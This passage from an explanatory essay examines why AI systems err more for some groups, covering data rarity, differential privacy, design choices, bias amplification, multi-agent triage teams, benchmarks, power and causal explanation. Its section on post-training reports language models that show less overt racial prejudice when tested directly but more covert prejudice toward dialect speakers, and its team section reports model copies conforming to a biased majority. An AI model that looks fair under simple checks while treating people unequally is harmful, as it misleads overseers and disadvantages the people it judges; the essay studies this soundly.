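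This closeness is dangerous because everything the model needs to learn about the minority lies in the short distance between the two solutions, where the gradients are tiny and training is slow. In one experiment, where the minority made up about 3% of the images, Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on the majority alone and then continued with all the data. The network needed on average 469 more epochs, or passes through the data, to reach the solution that included the minority, although its weights changed by only 0.6% of their overall size. They describe a normal training budget as a few hundred epochs.

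Language models show the same delay on a smaller scale. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy stopped improving after about five epochs. In a minority of examples, the two sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first, and accuracy on these kept rising until about the tenth epoch.

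Longer training helps a minority only when the input contains the information needed to make accurate predictions for it. It would not have helped group B in the earlier two-group example, where the model already followed the best available rule.

### Privacy noise

A trained model can reveal facts about the people in its data. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that no single record has much influence on the result. Apart from a tiny allowance, it guarantees that

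P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. To provide this protection, developers usually change each training step so that the program calculates a separate gradient for every example, clips it to a maximum length, adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and then adjusts the weights.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed why rare examples lose the most accuracy. In a set of handwritten digits, they cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. In ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s started with a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits, because the model had not yet learned the 8s well. Clipping gradients to a length of 1 removes over nine-tenths of a gradient of length 12 but at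 most two-thirds of one shorter than 3. A batch of 256 pictures also held only two or three 8s, so their clipped gradients were small compared with the added noise.

Without privacy protection, the model correctly classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, one of the common digits. Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. Together they lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%. Longer training did not close the gap. The privacy guarantee was also weak, since its ε of 6.23 allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 500.

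The researchers found the same pattern in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Privacy protection reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Rarity was not the only influence, since the private model still classified reptiles well in a set of nature photographs where they were fairly rare. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) adds that the effect does not grow steadily with the strength of the protection, and that a lower clipping limit can delay it because it requires less noise.

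Changing the design can also reduce these errors. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) adjusts the clipping for each group and reports that this makes the loss of accuracy less unequal. But the method requires knowing which group each example belongs to, so it faces the problem of missing labels that Hooker describes.

A defender of the data view can fairly answer that the model did worse on 8s only because they were rare, and that 5,000 more of them would have solved the problem. Extra examples of handwritten digits are easy to get, but for a small population or a rare disease they may not exist.

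### Whether a rule can itself be biased

Some researchers object to the design view on principle, arguing that an algorithm is mathematics and mathematics cannot be prejudiced. Stinson replies that this depends on what "algorithm" means. She uses the word for a set of rules for carrying out a particular task, which is more than a formula but less than a whole computer system with its users and owners. The same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

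Her simplest case is the alphabetical order that delayed some children's online classes in Toronto. She calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The surname therefore acted as a proxy for ethnicity. No data were missing or wrong, so there was nothing in the dataset to fix. The school boards could instead have changed the rule, for example by using a lottery, which would have spread the delay over all surnames.

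One reply is that whether alphabetical order is biased depends on who is being ordered and what the order is used for. If surnames had been spread evenly across ethnic groups, or if there had been enough teachers on the first day, the same rule would not have disadvantaged any ethnic group. Stinson largely accepts this, since her contrast with the exam hall depends on it.

The reply is correct, but it does not show that only data can be biased, because whether a dataset is skewed also depends on the population it is used for. A collection of Senegalese faces would be skewed for a product sold in Norway but suitable for one sold in Senegal. If dependence on a population meant that a rule could not be biased, no dataset could be biased either. The reply does show that nobody can certify a rule as fair from its text alone, because they also need to know whom it will affect and what it will decide.

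Stinson's second case is k-means, a standard method that divides data points into k clusters by placing k centres as close to the points as possible overall. In an invented example of the difficulty, a road has 100 homes at kilometre 0, 100 at kilometre 10 and 5 at kilometre 30, and a planner wants to place two clinics to minimise the total distance from homes to their nearest clinic.

| Clinic locations | Total distance for the 200 homes | Total distance for the 5 homes | Sum |
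|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres 0 and 10 | 0 km | 100 km | 100 km |
| Kilometres 5 and 30 | 1,000 km | 0 km | 1,000 km |

The method selects the first plan, which leaves the five distant homes 20 km from a clinic, even though the records it uses are complete and accurate. The result follows from the decision to minimise a sum, and a planner who minimised the longest journey would choose differently. Stinson cites a modified version of k-means that gives a small, distant group its own centre. Group size still matters, because the ordinary method would also place a clinic at kilometre 30 if there were 100 homes there.

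In 2020 a rule of this kind affected students across the UK. The authorities had cancelled final school exams because of the pandemic, so they used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. If no student at a school had ever earned the top grade, the algorithm could not give it to anyone there. Grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Stinson argues that the unfairness came from letting a school's past results limit an individual student's grade. On this account, the training data were not at fault, because they covered every school's exam record.

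### Exaggerated associations

Bias amplification occurs when a model exaggerates an association in its training data. It is a test of the design view, because a model that only reflected its data would reproduce the association at its original strength.

An ordinary training objective can by itself amplify a skew in the data. Suppose 70% of the people cooking in a set of photographs are women, and a classifier must guess the gender of a cook whose face and body it cannot make out. Guessing "woman" 70% of the time would make it right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always guessing "woman" would make it right in 70%. Training for accuracy therefore favours always guessing "woman", which turns a 70% association in the data into a 100% association in the classifier's guesses.

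Whether this happens in practice depends partly on the algorithm. *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021), a companion paper by Stinson, discusses collaborative filtering, which recommends items that similar users liked and tends to over-recommend popular items. *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) compared several such algorithms on the same book ratings. Most recommended a larger share of American authors than readers had in their own histories. The three that did not were also the ones that did not favour popular books. Because the ratings were the same, the data alone cannot explain the difference.

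Image generators are a less clear case than they first seemed. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the share of men and women in various occupations in Stable Diffusion's training images and in its output. The model appeared to amplify the skews considerably, but the researchers traced much of the effect to a difference in wording. The training captions often stated a person's gender, and their prompts did not.

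In a hypothetical set of 100 training images of engineers, 30 show women, and 20 of those have captions such as "female engineer". The other 70 show men, and 5 of those have captions that mention gender. This leaves 75 images with captions that just say "engineer", of which 10, or 13%, show women. A generator that returned 13% women for the prompt "an engineer" would match the images whose captions resemble the prompt, though it would appear to have more than halved the 30% in its data. When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for such differences, the amplification decreased drastically. This accounts for much of what had looked like a fault in the model's design, but users who type "an engineer" still get the more skewed result.

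Dooley and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, compared face recognition networks with different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) trained on the same faces, and found that they differed in fairness as well as accuracy. They then used an automatic search over architectures and training settings to find networks that did better on both than the standard ones. Developers who choose an architecture for its accuracy and try to correct its bias afterwards may therefore be starting from a poor choice.

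### Prejudice that post-training leaves behind

During post-training, human feedback teaches language models to avoid offensive answers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested whether this training removes prejudice or only its open expression. They gave models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers, without mentioning race.

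All the models tested were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, to convict them of a crime and to sentence them to death. Larger models and those trained with human feedback showed less overt prejudice when a question named a racial group, but more covert prejudice in response to dialect. The tasks were artificial, and no court was using these models to sentence people.

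A plausible explanation is that people giving feedback notice and correct insults to a named group, but don't notice a slightly worse job recommendation for someone who writes in dialect. The prejudice could still come from the pretraining text. On this reading, the design of post-training determined which part of the prejudice a simple test would find. The models are now several generations old, so these results describe the problem as it was in 2024.

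### Teams of models

Developers increasingly combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses a case before deciding, partly in the hope that the copies will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) examined what happens in such teams to a bias that all the members share. They took 120 real cases from a hospital emergency department and wrote several versions of each that differed only in the word for the patient's race. Teams of five copies of one model then rated the urgency of each case on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

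The researchers repeated this with five models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and with four team arrangements. Depending on the arrangement, members could read everyone's answers, only those of two neighbours in a ring, or only that of the previous member in a chain, or they could communicate through a central member. After two rounds of discussion, a final step combined the five answers.

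Changing the race word altered the models' independent first ratings by at least one level in 6% to 11% of cases. In most of these, the version with a Black patient received the more urgent rating. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team's final decision was on average more urgent for Black patients, by between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. Discussion did not change the average difference over all combinations, which was 0.044 of a level before and after, equivalent to moving about four patients in a hundred by one level.

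This is to be expected, because combining five opinions can cancel out one member's random error but not a systematic error that all five share. In one case, three of the five members had rated the Black version more urgent than the white one. The other two had treated the versions alike but adopted the majority's view in the first round, making the team unanimous.

The arrangement itself made less difference than Wang and colleagues suggest. They stress that every model had at least one arrangement in which the gap grew or stayed the same, and that this arrangement varied between models. But the gap also varied between arrangements in the first ratings, which the members gave before any communication. For Mistral, it ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 in those ratings, a wider range than the 0.019 to 0.069 in its final decisions. Only chance can explain the variation in the first ratings, so the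 differences between arrangements in the final decisions could also be noise. The direction of the bias is well supported, since the gap never reversed in 60 runs.

The models were about equally accurate for both groups, measured against the hospital's own ratings, so a check of error rates would have found almost no bias. The bias appears only when someone runs the same patient through the system twice, changing only the patient's race. Wang and colleagues argue that it matters even though it gave Black patients faster care, because emergency staff are limited and urgency should depend on a patient's condition.

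Several attempts to reduce the gap failed. Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting race words from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the members' ratings already contained the bias. Asking every member to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving each member a different racial version of the same patient worked better. The gap between members who saw a Black patient and those who saw a white one shrank by 67% to 94% when all members could read one another's answers, but it persisted or grew in the chain.

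Deleting the race word before any member reads the case is simpler. It necessarily removes the gap, and accuracy stayed about the same. That works in an experiment where a single word reveals the patient's race, but real medical records can reveal it through other details.

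## The view that errors follow from who holds power

On the power view, gaps in error rates depend on who collects the training data and who decides when a model is good enough to release. They also depend on whom these people answer to and who has no say in their decisions.

The view that errors follow from who holds power is useful only if power is defined narrowly. Power over an AI system is the ability to decide what gets recorded, which problems get funded, who labels the data and under what instructions, what counts as a correct answer, who tests the system and who can refuse it. The view holds that a group suffers more errors when it has no part in these decisions and the decision-makers lose little by neglecting it.

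### One error traced through the decisions

In 2015 Facebook, which required real names, cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America because its software did not recognise their names as real. The software flagged names with several words or unusual capital letters. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, grant that skewed data may explain the error, since Anglo-Western names dominate and others are underrepresented. They call this explanation insufficient because it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needed a real-name policy.

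Any such system depends on all the decisions in the definition. Facebook's records probably held few names like these. The company chose to target false names, so wrongly rejecting a real one was a side effect. Whoever labelled the examples or wrote the rules worked with the company's idea of a name, and the company decided which answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the failure, because the affected users were a tiny share of the total. Users could not refuse the check, because Facebook enforced it automatically.

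This view suggests giving users a right to contest the decision before they lose their accounts, or ending the policy. Either change would also have protected groups the engineers had never thought of. Adding Indigenous names to the training data would have helped these users, but the next group with unfamiliar names would have had to lose its accounts before anyone noticed the problem.

### The people who commission the data

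Miceli and colleagues take the phrase "studying up" from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her discipline to study elites as well as the powerless. They argue that research on training data has mostly studied people with less power. Many studies treat the personal opinions of the workers who label data as a major source of bad labels, and look for ways to detect and correct them. This assumes that workers are free to follow their own judgement.

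Interviews with data labellers in Argentina and Venezuela suggest that they have little freedom to depart from clients' instructions. Clients set the instructions and may relabel the results, and platforms can ban workers who do not comply. The workers in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour. One Venezuelan worker was a retired woman whose monthly pension was worth one dollar, so she depended on her pay from a labelling platform. Miceli and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the companies that order the data, and that the records accompanying a dataset should show who chose its categories and how. They also suggest treating a worker's disagreement as a possible sign of a problem in the data.

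The interviews show that the workers are dependent, but not how much their dependence changes the labels. An experiment could measure this by giving the same images to workers from two countries and splitting each group between two sets of instructions. If the labels differed more between countries than between instructions, that would support the existing research's focus on workers' opinions.

Power over categories is harder to notice than power over labels. Miceli and colleagues quote Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who studied the categories in image datasets, as saying that naming a thing is "a means of reifying the existence of that category". They mean that naming an invented category makes it look like a fact of nature. The gender classifiers in *Gender Shades* could output only "male" or "female", so every possible output was wrong for a person who is neither. Adding more photographs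 with those two labels could not have corrected this error.

The AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued in a 2020 essay in *Nature* that people should ask how an AI system shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair, since almost any system can be made to fit those words. A face recognition system that is equally accurate for everyone passes a common test of fairness, but it may let an oppressive government track its opponents more reliably.

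Abeba Birhane, who also audited the LAION datasets, grounds this position in relational ethics. She holds that people exist through their relations with others, so nobody can understand an injustice by examining individuals, or a dataset, in isolation. Work on a system should therefore begin with the people it harms most, who often notice what its designers miss. She also puts understanding ahead of prediction. For example, a bank whose model correctly predicts more unpaid loans in one district should find out why people there cannot pay before it acts on the prediction. And because societies change, she thinks engineers cannot settle what is fair once and for all.

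Miceli and colleagues go further than their argument requires when they write that data never represent an absolute truth and are therefore always biased. If no answer were truer than any other, Facebook's software would have made no error. The Indigenous users had a grievance because their names were real and the company had got them wrong.

### Structural injustice

An account based on power need not allege a conspiracy. The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for social processes that regularly disadvantage some groups and benefit others, although most of the people involved follow accepted rules and mean no harm. Her best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car and then cannot pay the deposit on a new flat. She may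 become homeless even though the developer, the landlords and her employer have all acted lawfully.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply this idea to AI testing. A benchmark is a set of test questions with accepted answers and a scoring method, used to rank models. High scores bring a developer customers, citations and prestige. Branford and Kraft argue that competition for high scores discourages developers from collecting data about parts of the world that the popular benchmarks neglect, because such data are expensive and would not raise their scores.

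An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. In a benchmark where 90% of the questions concern the West,

score = 0.9 × accuracy on Western questions + 0.1 × accuracy on other questions

Raising accuracy on the Western questions by ten percentage points raises the score by 9 points, while the same improvement on the other questions raises it by 1. A developer interested only in the score would therefore work on the other questions only if a point of accuracy there took less than a ninth of the resources. No one has to be prejudiced for this to happen. The benchmark's creators may have written questions about what they knew, and the developer may just want the highest score.

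Real benchmarks do have such skews. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks that Kraft co-wrote. Several contained too many questions about men and about Western places, and elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. The argument is plausible because it rests on incentives, but no experiment yet shows how much these skews widen the error gaps of models that developers tune to these benchmarks.

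Young distinguished five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking. Two of the four bear directly on error gaps. Marginalisation excludes people from useful participation, as when researchers on less common languages get little recognition because the prominent benchmarks test English. Cultural imperialism treats one group's outlook as the norm for everyone, as when a test of Western knowledge is treated as a test of general knowledge. The other two, exploitation and powerlessness, mainly concern researchers and data workers who work under rules they did not set, and users who must trust the scores without being able to check them.

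A company can also have power over the tests used to judge its own systems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organizations kept the funding secret until then, and they agreed only verbally that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This case concerns whether scores can be trusted, and it does not show that any group suffered more errors. But control over tests matters more where scores have legal force. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, so whoever designs the accepted test influences which systems reach the market.

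Young's theory makes it hard to say who should act, since everyone contributes a little. The philosopher Maeve McKeown therefore divides structural injustice into three kinds. The injustice is pure when nobody has the power to change the structure, avoidable when powerful agents could change it but do not, and deliberate when they maintain the structure for their own gain. McKeown's example of avoidable injustice is homelessness in rich countries, whose governments could end it. Her example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, where multinational companies threaten to leave a country if wages rise.

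Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as avoidable. They argue that no single company created the race, but that the large laboratories have a real capacity to change it. This is hard to show, because a laboratory that was the only one to ignore the popular benchmarks might lose customers to its rivals. The quick repairs that followed *Gender Shades* are better evidence that a gap can be avoidable, since Microsoft and Face++ evidently had the means to fix most of the problem once they had a reason to.

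### The executive order on "woke AI"

Much of this scholarship draws on feminist and postcolonial thought, but people with very different politics make a similar diagnosis. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, blames developers for building ideology into AI models, above all "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), at the expense of accuracy. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. The order attributes these changes to the priority given to DEI requirements in training.

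This argument is also about who decides what counts as a correct answer. It depends on neutral truth being available as a standard, which Miceli and colleagues deny. It is also an allegation of deliberate choices by developers, whereas Miceli and colleagues mostly describe ordinary business practice.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A political lean that a model absorbs from web text, like the one Ceron and colleagues found in models before post-training, would not obviously break the neutrality rule, because nobody encoded it on purpose. The order covers only government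 purchases, and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate the private market. But a vendor whose contract ends for non-compliance must pay for the model's removal.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, user guidance and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests. The memo omits the words "such as DEI" from its statement of the neutrality principle. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves, which leaves the power to test with the companies that supply the models.

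The requirements became milder in at least one set of contracts. After two rounds of public comments, the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, cut the list of principles and most mentions of them from its AI clause, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The clause became mandatory for the agency's new contracts on 19 October 2026. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which critics find too vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could call any content they dislike ideological and refuse to work with the company.

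The order remained in force. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and gives military buyers model contract language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Supporters of the order fear developers' power to define a correct answer, while McSherry worries that the order gives officials a similar power.

### Whether models reflect their creators

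Both camps assume that a language model reflects the outlook of the people who build it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models of that year from the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Israel and the Gulf. Models' answers to direct questions about politics tend to vary with the wording, so the researchers used an indirect method. They asked each model to describe a political figure, for example "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

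They did this for 3,991 people, in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations a model supported. Each person had tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. Averaging the ratings for each of the 61 tags gave every combination of model and language a political profile of 61 numbers. These profiles differed most along a line from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. The second most important line accounted for 11.3% and mainly separated criticism of China from support for free markets and a world with several great powers.

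Ratings varied with both the language used and the model's origin. Models were more favourable to supporters of human rights, equality and environmental protection in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Western models favoured people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models were relatively positive about people with pro-Russian tags. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. Most of the people the Chinese models rated higher were Soviet, North Korean, Russian or Chinese leaders. This comparison does not separate the effect of a model's origin from that of the language.

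Comparisons within one country and one language avoid this problem. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Baidu's model was closer to China and Russia, and Alibaba's closer to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba aims to do well on international leaderboards. If so, customers and benchmarks shaped the two Chinese models at least as much as their creators' convictions.

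The study's title overstates its results. The researchers measured the models' outlook but inferred the creators' from nationality and reputation. Some results do not fit those reputations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's. Only two models represented the Arab countries. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so differences in ratings could come from how the models interpret the descriptions as well as how they write them. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

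People other than a model's creators can also leave their outlook in it. Media scripted by the Chinese state appear in training datasets, and additional training on such media made one open model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. In this case, a government has power over what gets recorded, and it doesn't need to own an AI company to have that power.

Buyl and colleagues oppose laws that would force models to be neutral, because whoever defines neutrality could abuse those laws. They would rather prevent monopolies and require companies to disclose their design choices. Their colleague Tijl De Bie says in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That is true of neutrality as a whole, but narrower standards are possible. For example, a tester can ask the same question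 about two political parties, changing only the name, and compare the answers. The budget office's memo mentions paired prompts of this kind. Such a test detects unequal treatment but cannot show whether a difference in the facts justifies it.

### Predictions that could fail

The main objection to the power view is that it can explain any outcome, so it cannot predict which errors will occur. If face recognition fails on a poor minority, defenders of the view can say that the developer neglected the group, and if it works well, they can say that the police wanted to watch the group. They can also explain why a company fixes a gap (to protect its reputation) or leaves it (it had no reason to care). When presented with evidence about data or design, they can reply that powerful people chose both.

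Part of this objection confuses a moral claim with a causal one. Miceli and colleagues object to accurate surveillance because they judge it harmful, and it would be strange if greater accuracy refuted that judgement. But the power view also offers a causal explanation of why some groups suffer more errors, and evidence must be able to contradict that explanation. At least two predictions follow from it.

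The first is that error gaps should track purchasing power when the quantity of data is the same. Suppose that two languages have equal amounts of text on the web, but the speakers of one are much richer. A developer has more to gain from hiring testers and paying for corrections in the richer language. A researcher could gather many such groups and fit the equation

error rate = a − b × log(amount of data) − c × log(purchasing power)

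Here b measures how much the error rate falls as data increase, and c measures how much it falls as purchasing power increases among groups with equal data. The power view predicts that c is greater than zero. Precise estimates of c at or near zero from many products would count against the view, and estimates below zero would count against it more strongly.

A positive value would be weaker evidence than it looks. Rich groups usually have more data, and researchers can measure the amount only roughly, so some of the effect of data may show up as an effect of purchasing power. Data quality and task difficulty could also differ between groups. Raw comparisons show little for the same reason. *The Silicon Gaze*, an audit of how ChatGPT ranks places, and tests across languages tend to find worse results for poorer places, but these places often have less data too. A stronger test would follow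 groups over time. If the view is right, when a company starts selling its product in a new country, errors there should fall faster than in similar countries where it does not sell, even if the available data grow at the same rate.

The test also depends on identifying the customer correctly. The customers for face recognition are police forces and border agencies, not the people photographed. The power view therefore predicts that developers will reduce the gaps that harm the buyer and neglect those that harm only the people photographed. The results from NIST fit this loosely. False positives, which can make an innocent person a suspect, differed between groups by much larger factors than false negatives, which can let a wanted person go. However, operators usually set these systems so that false positives are very rare, and ratios between very small rates can be large for purely statistical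 reasons. A false positive at a border can also admit an impostor, which does harm the buyer.

The second prediction is that gaps should close first where the people affected can hurt developers through lawsuits, lost sales or bad publicity. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* could not test this because it had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, the two companies that the first audit had not publicly named.

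An experiment could supply the missing comparison. An auditor would test 40 products, privately tell each developer about its product's gaps, and publish the results for 20 products chosen at random. A year later the auditor would retest all 40. Because every developer would have been told about its gaps, any difference between the two sets should come from the publicity. If the gaps shrank equally in both sets, that would count against the prediction. If they shrank more in the published set, pressure would have mattered, but the experiment would not show whether the companies had responded with new data or a new design.

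The executive order allows a similar test with the opposite politics, because it lets a large customer impose costs on developers whose models it considers ideological. If power over purchases shapes models, companies that depend heavily on federal contracts should have moved their models further towards the order's two principles since the contract terms took effect than companies that sell little to the government. Researchers would need the models' answers from before and after the change, and a measure of political lean that both supporters and critics of the order accept in advance. If both groups' models moved equally, the change could reflect public opinion or new training methods, and the result would count against the power view because the effect should be easy to find in this case.

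## Whether the explanations compete or describe one causal chain

The data view and the power view can both be true of the same error. People with power over an AI project decide what gets recorded, the records become training data, and the model learns patterns from that data that lead to errors. Stinson describes such a chain for face analysis. She attributes the high error rates for Black women to a shortage of their faces in the training data, and the shortage to wider conditions, such as the lack of diversity in computer science departments and the uneven spread of research opportunities around the world.

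If this chain were the whole story, the data would screen off power from the errors. That means that once someone knows the data, learning who holds power tells them nothing more about the errors:

probability of an error, given the data and who holds power = probability of an error, given the data

The invented figures below show what this implies for a group with little influence over developers. In the first column of error rates, a group's influence affects only how much data developers collect about it. In the second, influence also affects how carefully they test the product on that group.

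| Group | Influence acts only through data | Influence also acts through testing |
|---|---|---|
| High influence, ample data | 10% | 10% |
| Low influence, scarce data | 30% | 40% |
| Low influence, ample data after a repair | 10% | 20% |

After the repair, power no longer affects the model's errors if influence acts only through data, but a gap of 10 percentage points remains if influence also acts through testing. Power is a cause of the original gap in both columns because low influence made the data scarce.

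### Paths that bypass the data

Power can affect errors without changing the mix of examples. For instance, a client's instructions determine which labels workers give to the same photographs. Holding the photographs fixed therefore does not remove the effect of power over labels, but holding both the photographs and their labels fixed might. Some of the disagreement between the two views is thus about what "data" means, since anyone who counts every label and category as data can attribute more to data.

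Power over a system's objective can affect its results even when the training data stay the same. Stinson gives the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which its designers optimised for engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, rather than for users' satisfaction or the reliability of sources. She argues that this put shareholders' and executives' interest in advertising revenue ahead of users' interests. A system with a different objective could learn from the same viewing records and recommend different videos.

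Benchmark tests can contribute to systematic errors by affecting the training data or independently of it. The competition for benchmark scores that Branford and Kraft criticise affects the data when it discourages developers from collecting more. But if a developer trains ten models on the same data and releases the one that scores highest on a mostly Western benchmark, it may discard a model that did better elsewhere. How a model is used also affects its errors. If a police force runs one face recognition model on blurred camera stills in one district and on sharp passport photographs in another, the first district will have more errors.

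Some biased devices have no training data. Automatic soap dispensers detect hands by the light they reflect, and they often fail for people with dark skin. Stinson thinks the designers probably gave these users low priority. She offers no direct evidence of that, but whatever the cause was, it did not involve training data.

### What it takes to be a cause

These claims about paths need a test for whether one thing causes another. On the interventionist account, one thing causes another if a person could in principle change the second by changing the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm. Moving the needle by hand does not bring a storm, because air pressure drives both the reading and the weather.

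*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) defines causation in terms of interventions. X causes Y in given background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changes the value of X would change the value of Y in those circumstances. The intervention must fully determine X, affect Y only through X, be unrelated to anything that affects Y by another route, and leave Y's other causes unchanged. Giving patients a drug fails this test if they recover because they expect the drug to work, since the treatment then affects recovery by a route other than the drug's chemistry.

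A test of the data view would retrain the same model on different data and change nothing else. The repairs that followed *Gender Shades* don't provide this test, because the companies may have changed their models as well as their data. A test of the power view would change who makes a decision and keep the data fixed. If the errors stayed the same, power would be what Woodward calls conditionally irrelevant, the interventionist counterpart of being screened off.

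The definition helps the power view in one respect, because it allows omissions to be causes. A gardener who forgets to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have saved it. Similarly, a company's failure to test a product on a group can cause that group's errors, and much of what proponents of the power view criticize is neglect of this kind. Some other theories of causation exclude omissions because they require a physical process connecting cause and effect.

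Under this definition, proponents of the power view must also specify which change would have prevented an error before their claim can be tested. "Giving a group more power" could mean a seat on a committee, a veto over release or a right to sue, and these changes could have very different effects.

### Different questions, different answers

An explanation answers a question, and the question usually contains a contrast. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, use the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This can mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate the apple, or why he ate the apple rather than something else. An answer to one version may be useless for the other.

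A model may fail on one face and succeed on others because its training data contained few faces like that one. Why the same people are underrepresented in one dataset after another is a separate question, and rarity can't be the answer because it is what needs explaining. An explanation has to cover where people get their pictures, who pays for the collection and whom they expect to use the product.

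Questions of this second kind often need a structural explanation, which explains what happens to a thing by describing the larger whole it belongs to. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, takes an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam does not fully explain her grade, because only one student could get an A even if several wrote original and thoughtful exams. Mary got it because her exam was the best in the class.

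In Haslanger's own example, she is playing with her dog and throws a ball with a treat inside, which rolls down a hill into a gully. To explain where the treat ended up, it is better to say that it was in the ball and the ball rolled into the gully than to trace the treat's every movement. That explanation would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger, and it suggests that stopping the ball would keep the treat out of the gully. Belonging to a whole does not always explain so much. If she had thrown a loose handful of treats, the fact that a treat was part of the handful would explain almost nothing about where it landed.

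Haslanger connects this to the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, which makes something happen now, and a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that result. When the Queen enters a room, her subject Clyde stands up. Her entrance is the trigger, and the etiquette that binds her subjects explains why he stands instead of clapping. The two causes need not compete, because they explain different things. Similarly, a particular photograph can trigger an error, while the way people assembled the training set explains why photographs like it have that effect.

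In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) apply structural explanation to machine learning. In their invented example, a technology company's hiring model repeatedly ranks men above women for senior posts. A standard method for dividing a model's score among its inputs shows that ten years of leadership experience added 0.4 to one man's score, while seven years added 0.2 to one woman's. This explains why the model ranked him above her, but not why it keeps ranking women lower.

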